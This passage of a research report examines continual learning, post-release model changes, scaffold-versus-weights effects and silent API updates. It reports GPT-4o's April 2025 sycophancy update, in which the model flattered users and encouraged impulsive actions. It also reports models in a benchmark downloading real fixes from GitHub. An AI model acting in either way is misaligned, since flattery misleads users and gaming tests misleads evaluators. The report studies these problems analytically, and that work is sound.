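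One customer's completion rate cannot show how much the stored experience itself contributed. Harvey's lawyers may have learned to write better requests in the same period, or the tasks may have become easier. A proper test would run the same agent twice through the same series of *n* tasks. In one run it would keep its notes, and in the other it would start every task with an empty memory. The average gain from stored experience would then be

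*G* = (1/*n*) Σₖ [*C*(*w₀*, *s₀*, *b₀*, *mₖ*) − *C*(*w₀*, *s₀*, *b₀*, ∅)],

where *mₖ* is what the agent has stored by the time it starts task *k*, and ∅ is an empty memory. Reviewing old sessions uses tokens too, so the agent without notes should get the same number of extra tokens to spend on its work. The tasks also have to differ enough that the notes do not simply contain the answers. Anthropic's RNA test came close to this design but does not give a value for *G*, because Anthropic raised the time and token limits as well.

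Some designs fall between saving notes and updating the main model's weights. Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model's weights stay fixed. Devotion AI Labs, a start-up that announced its founding team in December 2026, is building a separate model that continuously learns how an organisation works. According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), this model improves users' prompts before they reach another company's frontier model. In both designs, someone who tested only the main model would see no change, even though the system as a whole was learning. An operator could still switch off the part that learns.

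### Catastrophic forgetting

Notes are popular partly because changing a model's weights can damage what it already knows. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of proficiency on old tasks when a model learns new ones. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Transformer*, and it remains a problem in large language models.

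It happens because a model does not keep each skill in a separate place. The same weights contribute to many skills, so a change that helps with one can harm another. Let *L*ₙ(*w*) measure a model's errors on new material and *L*ₒ(*w*) its errors on old material. A small training step on the new material changes the weights to

*w′* = *w* − *η*∇*L*ₙ(*w*),

where *η* is the size of the step and the gradient ∇*L*ₙ(*w*) is the direction in which errors on the new material rise fastest. The effect on the old material is approximately

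*L*ₒ(*w′*) − *L*ₒ(*w*) ≈ −*η* ∇*L*ₒ(*w*) · ∇*L*ₙ(*w*).

Errors on the old material also fall if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, and rise if they point in opposing directions, which makes it negative. Training on new material alone doesn't prevent these increases, and they can add up over thousands of steps.

One way to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier is to mix old examples with the new ones, so that training also penalises errors on the old material. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. The added weights take little compute to train and are easy to remove, but Transformer reports that the method works for small updates and cannot handle larger changes in skill.

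### A model that writes its own training material

In June 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced SEAL, a much-discussed attempt at weight learning in which a model produces the material for its own fine-tuning (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the originals.

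SEAL has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model receives something new, such as a passage of text, and writes a self-edit *e*, which may contain training examples, training settings or both. Fine-tuning on the self-edit changes the weights from *w* to *w′*. The model with weights *w′* then takes a test on the new material. The reward is

*r* = 1 if the model does better with *w′* than with *w*, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

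In the outer loop, the researchers train the model on the self-edits that earned a reward, so it gets better at writing them. In the experiment with passages, they rewarded only the best of several self-edits.

That experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and passages from SQuAD, a set of texts with questions and answers. After training, the model had to answer the questions without seeing the passage. The researchers tried this with one passage at a time and with 200 passages together, which had 974 questions in total.

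| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Most of the gain came from notes that spelled out the text's implications, and the outer loop then improved the notes. SEAL led GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only 0.7 points with one passage but by 4.4 points with 200.

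A system that stored each passage and looked it up when needed would probably have done better than any of these methods. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the base model understands the passages when they are in its prompt, so such a system should answer most of the questions without any training. Learning facts through the weights makes more sense when there is too much text to look up, or when the model has to combine many facts that can't be identified in advance.

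In the other experiment, Zweiger and colleagues tested a skill by giving a 1-billion-parameter model some puzzles from the original ARC-AGI benchmark. In each puzzle, the model must work out a visual rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Here a self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as whether to rotate or flip the examples to make more training data and how fast to train. With the examples in its prompt and no training, the model solved none of the puzzles. Self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% of the time after it.

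An October 2026 column in Mint describes this result as a model going from solving none of the test puzzles to solving more than 70% of them. That percentage is actually the share of self-edits that worked. The model produced five self-edits for each of the eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) worked. At least six puzzles must have had a successful self-edit, but a user with a new puzzle would not know which of the five to trust. The researchers had also selected only puzzles that the model could solve after training with the best settings people had found, so those settings scored 100% by design.

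The two experiments suggest that stored text is enough for many facts, while changing the weights can help a model with a skill it fails to pick up from examples in its prompt. This conclusion is tentative, because a larger model might have learned the puzzles' rules from the examples alone.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested the effect of successive self-edits. They updated the model on a series of passages and, after each update, retested it on all the earlier ones. Its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent forgetting, and the researchers wanted to see how bad the problem was without one.

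The method also takes a lot of computation. To calculate each reward, the researchers had to fine-tune and test a whole model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if done one at a time. Every passage also needed questions with known answers, which ordinary conversations with users don't provide. Cursor avoids this difficulty by using people's reactions as the reward, but this led it to reward the wrong behaviour.

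### Attempts to prevent forgetting

*STABLE* (October 2025), a follow-up to SEAL, identifies the lack of any check on new edits as a key limitation of SEAL. It keeps SEAL's method of writing edits but adds a gate that measures how much each edit harms earlier learning, then accepts, rejects or shrinks the edit. Cursor's regression tests do a similar job for a whole checkpoint, and both checks protect only the abilities they measure.

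In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Google researchers Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) try to let models move what they pick up from a prompt into long-term memory, which current models cannot do. Their method alternates between two phases, according to *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a Search Engine Journal article for people who work on websites' search rankings. While "awake", the model takes in new information and keeps it in short-term components. While "asleep", it takes in nothing new. It first transfers selected information into previously unused parameters, so that new facts do not have to overwrite old ones. It then generates its own practice examples, filters them and trains on those that remain.

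The researchers taught a model to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another. Ordinary fine-tuning and learning from the prompt both made it forget earlier languages, but with the sleep method it forgot almost nothing. The sleep method also did better than an earlier self-editing method at learning facts from documents. However, the experiments used open models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and documents are tidier than conversations with users. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has not said how much computing a sleep phase requires, and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results.

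Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was sceptical of Nested Learning, the Google project that preceded this one. He told Transformer that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". In his view, a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it was trying to solve. People still did both for the Google model, and they also do both for Composer, since Cursor's engineers decide what counts as a reward.

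A model can also change its own weights without learning from use. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by the newspaper's automated newsroom, describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited some of its weights with code. In the best of eight reported sessions, its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model worked on practice problems in a closed research environment and had no users. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

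### Have leading developers released a model that keeps learning?

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that any frontier developer had released a model whose weights keep updating during use, although a prominent Anthropic researcher had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. The October column in Mint states that released models have fixed weights and that AI laboratories have not yet shipped any that keep learning. In November, Search Engine Journal described Google's sleep method as research that the company had not linked to any product or release date. In December, Tech.eu reported that the reasoning models businesses use do not continuously learn from their work, so employees have to keep guiding them as if the models were new to the company.

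Leading developers are still delivering improvements as new, numbered models. *AI #195*, a November newsletter by Zvi, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google among the latest releases. But new version numbers do not prove that the weights stay fixed between releases, because a developer can change a model without telling users. The press reports are also indirect evidence. One is an opinion column, another concerns search rankings, and the third covers a start-up that benefits from the problem it describes.

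The technical evidence points to obstacles other than safety concerns, although the column in Mint suggests that only those concerns are likely to be holding developers back. SEAL forgot earlier passages after repeated updates, Google has tested its remedy only on small models, and Cursor had to repair its reward function at least twice. Mark Girolami, Devotion's chief scientist, is more optimistic about the underlying technology. He attributes the lack of continual learning mainly to how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily to a fundamental limit of the models.

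Composer comes closest to an exception. Its weights stay fixed within each cycle, but if Cursor deploys a new checkpoint every five hours, a programmer may start a project with one model and finish it the same day with another. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 and 2.5 are based on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Any tests that Moonshot ran before releasing Kimi K2.5 therefore measured the model Cursor started from, not the checkpoints that programmers use.

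## How much of the improvement after release comes from learning?

A programmer who finds that Cursor's agent has improved over three months may be using new weights, a new scaffold or both. Even if the new weights explain the whole gain, Cursor may have trained them on artificial exercises rather than on data from its users. Companies rarely publish the controlled experiments needed to separate these causes.

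### Four tests instead of two

Most comparisons are between an old product and a new one, which differ in several ways at once. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the scaffold, a tester has to run both the old weights *w₀* and the new weights *w₁* in each of the two scaffolds, the old *s₀* and the new *s₁*. The scores in this example are invented and give the percentage of tasks solved.

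| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 55 |
| New weights | 45 | 65 |

The product as a whole gained 25 points. In the old scaffold the new weights add 5 points, but in the new scaffold they add 10. The new scaffold likewise adds 15 points to the old weights and 20 to the new ones. The difference is called the interaction:

*I* = *C*(*w₁*, *s₁*) − *C*(*w₁*, *s₀*) − *C*(*w₀*, *s₁*) + *C*(*w₀*, *s₀*) = 65 − 45 − 55 + 40 = 5.

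So 5 points come from the weights alone, 15 from the scaffold alone, and 5 appear only when both are new. This could happen if the new scaffold lets the model hand subtasks to copies of itself, and the developer trained the new weights to do that well. It would be arbitrary to credit the last 5 points to either change. A company that installed the weights first would record gains of 5 and then 20, while one that installed the scaffold first would record 15 and then 10. A tester could split those 5 points equally and report 7.5 points for the weights and 17.5 for the scaffold, but the equal split is only a convention.

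The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the tasks, the inference budget *b*, the stored experience *m* and the grading. The budget is hard to control because scaffolds use tokens at very different rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the model Qwen 3.6 Plus on 50 command-line tasks. It solved 48% of them in the Goose scaffold and 50% in OpenCode, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens for each solved task. Without a token limit, the test measures the combined effect of *s* and *b*, but a strict limit may stop the scaffold that uses more tokens before it finishes.

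Changes to the test can also raise a score, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The old grading software had failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because it could not apply its own tests over files the models had edited. After the repair, no run failed for that reason, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

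Finally, scores vary even when nothing changes. According to Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, other researchers ran one model in one scaffold ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got results up to 6 points apart. The interaction is especially hard to measure, because it combines the errors of four scores. If each score in the invented example came from an independent set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the interaction would be

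√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 500] ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points, so an interaction of 5 points could easily be chance. Using the same tasks in all four tests reduces the error, and so does repeating each test.

### Studies that cross models with scaffolds

In August 2026, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) still described how scaffold effects vary by model as under-studied. Several 2026 studies test at least some combinations of model and scaffold. The most careful is by Liu and Han, who ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs of every model. The scaffolds were Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Liu and Han cut off internet access because in early runs 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had downloaded the real fix from GitHub.

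No scaffold was consistently best. On 445 tasks of ordinary difficulty, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same scaffold did. But some pairings of model and scaffold did much better or worse than others. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. This deficit was associated with answers that hit the output length limit, because OpenCode does not continue such answers.

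The study also includes a real model update, in which DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han ran both models on the 45 hardest tasks. The table gives the number solved, averaged where they ran a combination twice.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Change | +1.5 | −1.5 | +8 |

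A programmer using OpenCode would have seen a gain of about 18 percentage points, while one using mini-SWE-agent would have seen a slight decline. This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented example, and here it is larger than the new model's average effect. But the sample is small, and V4-Flash ran only once in two of the scaffolds. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

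DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), claims that the model's skills transfer well across scaffolds and links this to the variety of tools and formats in its synthetic training data. Liu and Han's results on the 445 ordinary tasks fit that claim, because any difference between scaffolds was probably under 3.2 points. They did not run V4-Flash on those tasks, so the effect of the new version there is unknown.

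Dan and colleagues measured the interaction between model and scaffold in another way. They ran three openly available models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and divided up the variance, a statistical measure of how much the results differed. The task explained 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between individual attempts. The model explained about nine times as much variance as the scaffold, and the interaction explained slightly more than the scaffold did on its own.

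These results do not show that weights cause nine-tenths of the improvement after release. The models came from three different developers, so the 2.65% reflects the gaps between competitors, not the effect of updating one model. Two of the three models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly. Vats and Golev also compare models from different companies, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in what they label a "model upgrade".

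A scaffold's effect also depends on the scaffold it replaces. GPT-4's tenfold gain on SWE-bench Lite came from replacing a crude early scaffold, and Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from keeping reasoning that another scaffold discarded. Liu and Han compared three mature products, and small differences among those don't rule out a large gain over a poor scaffold.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ordinary scaffold updates in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by testing one fixed Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold built for that family of models. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Every attempt was stopped after ten minutes, which may have hidden gains from releases that worked for longer, and 50 tasks are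 too few to rule out a modest improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that months of work on a scaffold have made the agent better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also report that users who notice a decline after a scaffold update usually blame the model. When an agent improves after an update, people can likewise wrongly credit the model.

### Training for one scaffold

Interactions become more likely when a developer trains a model inside the scaffold that will run it. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests this with models fine-tuned for the SWE-agent scaffold. The task was to write a missing piece of code for Django, a large web software project. The fine-tuned models beat the original ones inside the scaffold, but the fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters lost its advantage outside it.

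That model scored 39.62 with ten steps in the scaffold and 66.57 without a scaffold. The scaffold did not provide the relevant files, so the model had to spend steps finding them, and even with 75 steps it reached only 63.51. A tester who used only the scaffold would have concluded that the new weights were better at coding, when much of the gain was skill at working in that particular environment. Liu and Han cite another experiment, in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to a different scaffold.

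One precaution is to include a scaffold that none of the models has seen. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tests models in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold its researchers wrote, and in a scaffold that one of the models had been trained in. For a risk assessment, a model's results in the scaffold it was trained in matter most if customers use the two together. The unfamiliar scaffold shows how much of the gain would remain if someone ran the weights in a different scaffold.

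### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are a good test case because both started from Kimi K2.5, so a better starting model cannot explain why one is stronger than the other.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's original training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the real product. The report gives scores for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold, along with the scores Moonshot published. The figures for Composer 2.5 come from Cursor's product page.

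| | Kimi K2.5, published by Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |

In Cursor's scaffold, further training added 8.6 points to Kimi's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages. But the resulting model, Composer 2, scores only 0.7 points above what Moonshot reported for Kimi in its own set-up. Part of the 8.6 points may therefore come from learning to use a scaffold that suited Kimi badly. The published scores may also differ in budget or number of attempts. To find out how much the training helps outside Cursor's scaffold, someone would have to run Composer 2 in Moonshot's set-up.

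On Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work, Composer 2 leads even Moonshot's figure by 10.9 points, so fit with the scaffold is less likely to explain the lead. The largest gain was on Cursor's own CursorBench, from 36.0% to 61.3%. Cursor draws those tasks from its engineers' sessions with its agent, so the benchmark is close to both the product and the training.

New weights can also raise a score by making a model more reliable at things it could already do. Some researchers argue that this is mostly what reinforcement learning does. In their view, the trained model finds a good solution on the first try more often, but solves few problems that it could not have solved before, given many tries. Cursor tested this by giving Composer 2 several attempts at each problem and counting the best one. Both the average and the best results improved during training, which suggests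 that the model learned to find some solutions it could not find before.

Composer 2.5 gained another 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to write it again. The program's existing tests check whether the new code works.

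Another new method gives feedback at the point where the model went wrong. If Composer calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point in the record and calculates how the model would have responded with it. Cursor then trains the model to respond that way without the reminder. This can directly correct an error that would barely affect the reward for a session of several hundred tool calls.

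None of this involves learning from customers, and Cursor's announcement does not mention live use. Live use may still have contributed, because Cursor had already trained Composer on users' reactions, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the extra training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. The company's account supports synthetic training as the main explanation but does not show how much each factor contributed.

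Even the 6.1 and 7.6 points may not come entirely from the new weights. Cursor's comparison with Composer 2.5 gives Composer 2 the same scores as the earlier technical report, so Cursor may have copied them instead of running the old model again. If it improved its scaffold in between, the comparison is between the old weights with the old scaffold and the new weights with the new scaffold (the top left and bottom right of the four-way table).

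Outsiders cannot easily fill in the other two scores, because Cursor offers Composer through its own products. They can run other companies' models in Cursor's scaffold, as the firm Artificial Analysis has done. On its index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's scaffold, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold. Those two models moved ahead of Composer, with scores of 67 and 65, when run in their own developers' scaffolds at high reasoning settings.

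### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's results for Mythos Preview cover two checkpoints with the same model name. The checkpoint that AISI reported on in April 2026 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what frontier AI can do.

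A doubling from 3 to 6 sounds large, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the probability that exactly *x* of the 9 successes would fall to the newer one is

*P*(*x*) = (10 choose *x*) × (10 choose 9 − *x*) / (20 choose 9).

For *x* = 6 this is 25,200/167,960, or about 0.15. Adding the probabilities of all other splits that are no more likely gives 62,120/167,960, a two-sided *p* of about 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

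Other results make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had failed to complete it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the newer version much stronger. The newer version was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the margin of error is wide (3 to 13 months). The older one was close to GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead.

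The token budgets appear to match, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in both rounds. AISI doesn't say in either post whether it used the same scaffold. If it improved the scaffold between April and May, some of the gain on the ranges could come from the scaffold rather than the checkpoint.

A bigger problem with treating this as growth after release is that both checkpoints apparently existed by release day. Epoch AI identifies the older one as an internal checkpoint and the newer one as the version Anthropic gave its first customers on 7 April through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. If that is right, the improvement appeared because AISI tested the stronger checkpoint later, and it could not have come from those customers' use of the released model. It is better evidence that a pre-deployment assessment can describe a weaker checkpoint than the one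 people receive.

### Isolating what users contributed

Composer 2.5 and Mythos Preview both have new weights, and in neither case does the public record show what the model learned from use. A developer could measure this by training two copies of the same checkpoint with the same method and amount of compute. One copy would train on data from deployment and the other on an equal amount of synthetic or expert-written material. Both would then take the same tests in the same scaffold, with the same budget and empty memory:

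*L* = *C*(*w*ᵤ, *s*, *b*, ∅) − *C*(*w*ₓ, *s*, *b*, ∅),

where *w*ᵤ are the weights trained on use and *w*ₓ are the weights of the control. *L* is the extra gain from learning from users instead of from other material. A third copy with no further training would show the total gain from each kind of data.

Cursor has already done this kind of experiment with continued training on code. It gave versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of this training, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. Cursor could vary the share of live-user data in the same way, although the result might be commercially sensitive.

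The closest available evidence is a published A/B test of live training, but it has no control trained on other data. Users' responses also cannot be soundly converted into a compute-equivalent gain to compare with the figures for prompts and scaffolds. The test suggests that live training had a small effect on the product, while the largest documented gains in capability came from scaffolds, token budgets and training material that developers made themselves. Learning from use may have contributed more than this to some released models, but no public measurement shows it.

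## How often are released models changed without notice, and can outsiders tell?

In a silent update, a provider changes a released model, or the system that serves it, without telling users at the time. Users often do not know that anything changed, so they cannot compare the old system with the new one. Researchers who monitored 189 services in 2025 detected a little under one suspected change per service per year, though the rate varied widely between companies. Outsiders can now detect very small changes for as little as 14 cents a year, but they usually cannot tell what changed or whether the model became more dangerous.

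### What one name can cover

Most software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Requests for a particular model go to an address called its endpoint. A provider can keep the model's name and endpoint the same while changing almost everything behind them.

A provider can replace a model's checkpoint or substitute a different model. Cursor replaces Composer's checkpoint as often as every five hours. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, in January 2026. Together AI recorded the switch in a public changelog, so the switch was silent only for customers who did not read the changelog.

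A provider can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

Routing software decides which server, and sometimes which model, answers each request. A provider could use it to send some traffic to a cheaper model at busy times. A provider can also quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly alters its calculations. Engineers regularly update the serving software that runs the model and picks each token of its answer.

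Replacing the checkpoint changes the weights *w*, and a new system prompt changes the scaffold *s*. Faults in routing or serving software can change the output even when *w* and *s* stay the same.

### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is supposed to refer to one fixed version. An alias, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. Choosing a snapshot is called pinning the version.

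A model's behaviour can change greatly while its alias, a name the provider can point to a different version, stays the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

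Pinning a model version should prevent unannounced changes, but customers have to trust the provider to keep that version fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate other AI agents. In May 2026, the evaluator had a strong measured effect, averaging 1.176 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers checked that they had used the same endpoint and concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference.

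The difference is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI has not confirmed a change, and a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce a result of exactly zero in every run. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but that doesn't rule out a change the following spring.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

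*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes in released models. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were prime and half composite (divisible by some smaller number other than 1). The researchers asked each question with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

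| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for an answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for an answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it classified almost every number as composite. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was improving or declining in general, though many people took the result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

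In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers without small factors. The March version of GPT-4 usually called these prime, while the June version usually called them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the guess had changed. The March version listed the possible divisors but did not try them.

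Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The March version scored 84% on this balanced set, but these composites were easier. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range used, 1,000 to 20,000, are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 composites right, for a score of 84%. Chen and colleagues mention that the March version recognised numbers divisible by 2 or 5. Its score is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it was guessing, although it does not prove that the model used this shortcut.

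The study's second mathematics task supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, which requires repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits. With instructions to work step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, by which time it had stopped showing its work. Without those instructions, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June.

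GPT-4 also seemed to get much worse at writing code. Chen and colleagues found that the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between two separately dated versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this fall but wrongly says it happened without any version change. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the newer version had begun to put explanatory text around its code, which stopped the output from running as it was. They also criticise the study for checking only whether the code ran, not whether it was correct, but the later version of the paper defines directly executable code as code that runs and passes its unit tests.

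Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that a model acquires its capabilities in initial training, and that later fine-tuning mainly brings them out or suppresses them. That division is less clear today, since Cursor's later training seems to have taught Composer 2 to find some solutions it could not find before. But the distinction still matters for risk assessment, because an update that only changes how a model answers can raise its score and expose an ability that earlier tests missed. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" before it reasoned, even when its reasoning then reached the opposite conclusion. In June it reasoned first, and its score rose by 26.6 points.

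### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its failed updates in unusual detail. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI began releasing another version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency to please the user that researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

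The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, the developer combines several rewards, and their relative weights determine which answers the model learns to prefer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

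An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while user ratings favour the flattering answer by 3 points. If the ratings have weight *λ* and the main reward has weight 1 − *λ*, the honest answer leads by

(1 − *λ*) × 1 − *λ* × 3 = 1 − 4*λ*.

Training favours honesty when *λ* is below one quarter and flattery when it is above. User ratings can therefore make training favour flattery even when they carry much less weight than the main reward. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

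The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the staff's concerns and released the new version.

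By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It promised to favour users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people try new versions before release.

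Three days later, it made more specific promises. It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, consider an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, and give more weight to the impressions of hands-on testers.

OpenAI did not actively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future ChatGPT updates, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

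OpenAI tests for severe risks when a model might be at the frontier, but it does not say whether it ran such tests on this update, and it publishes system cards only for major launches. The episode is strong evidence that an incremental update can change behaviour in ways OpenAI's tests miss, but it offers no evidence about whether the model's dangerous capabilities changed.

### Faults that need no new model

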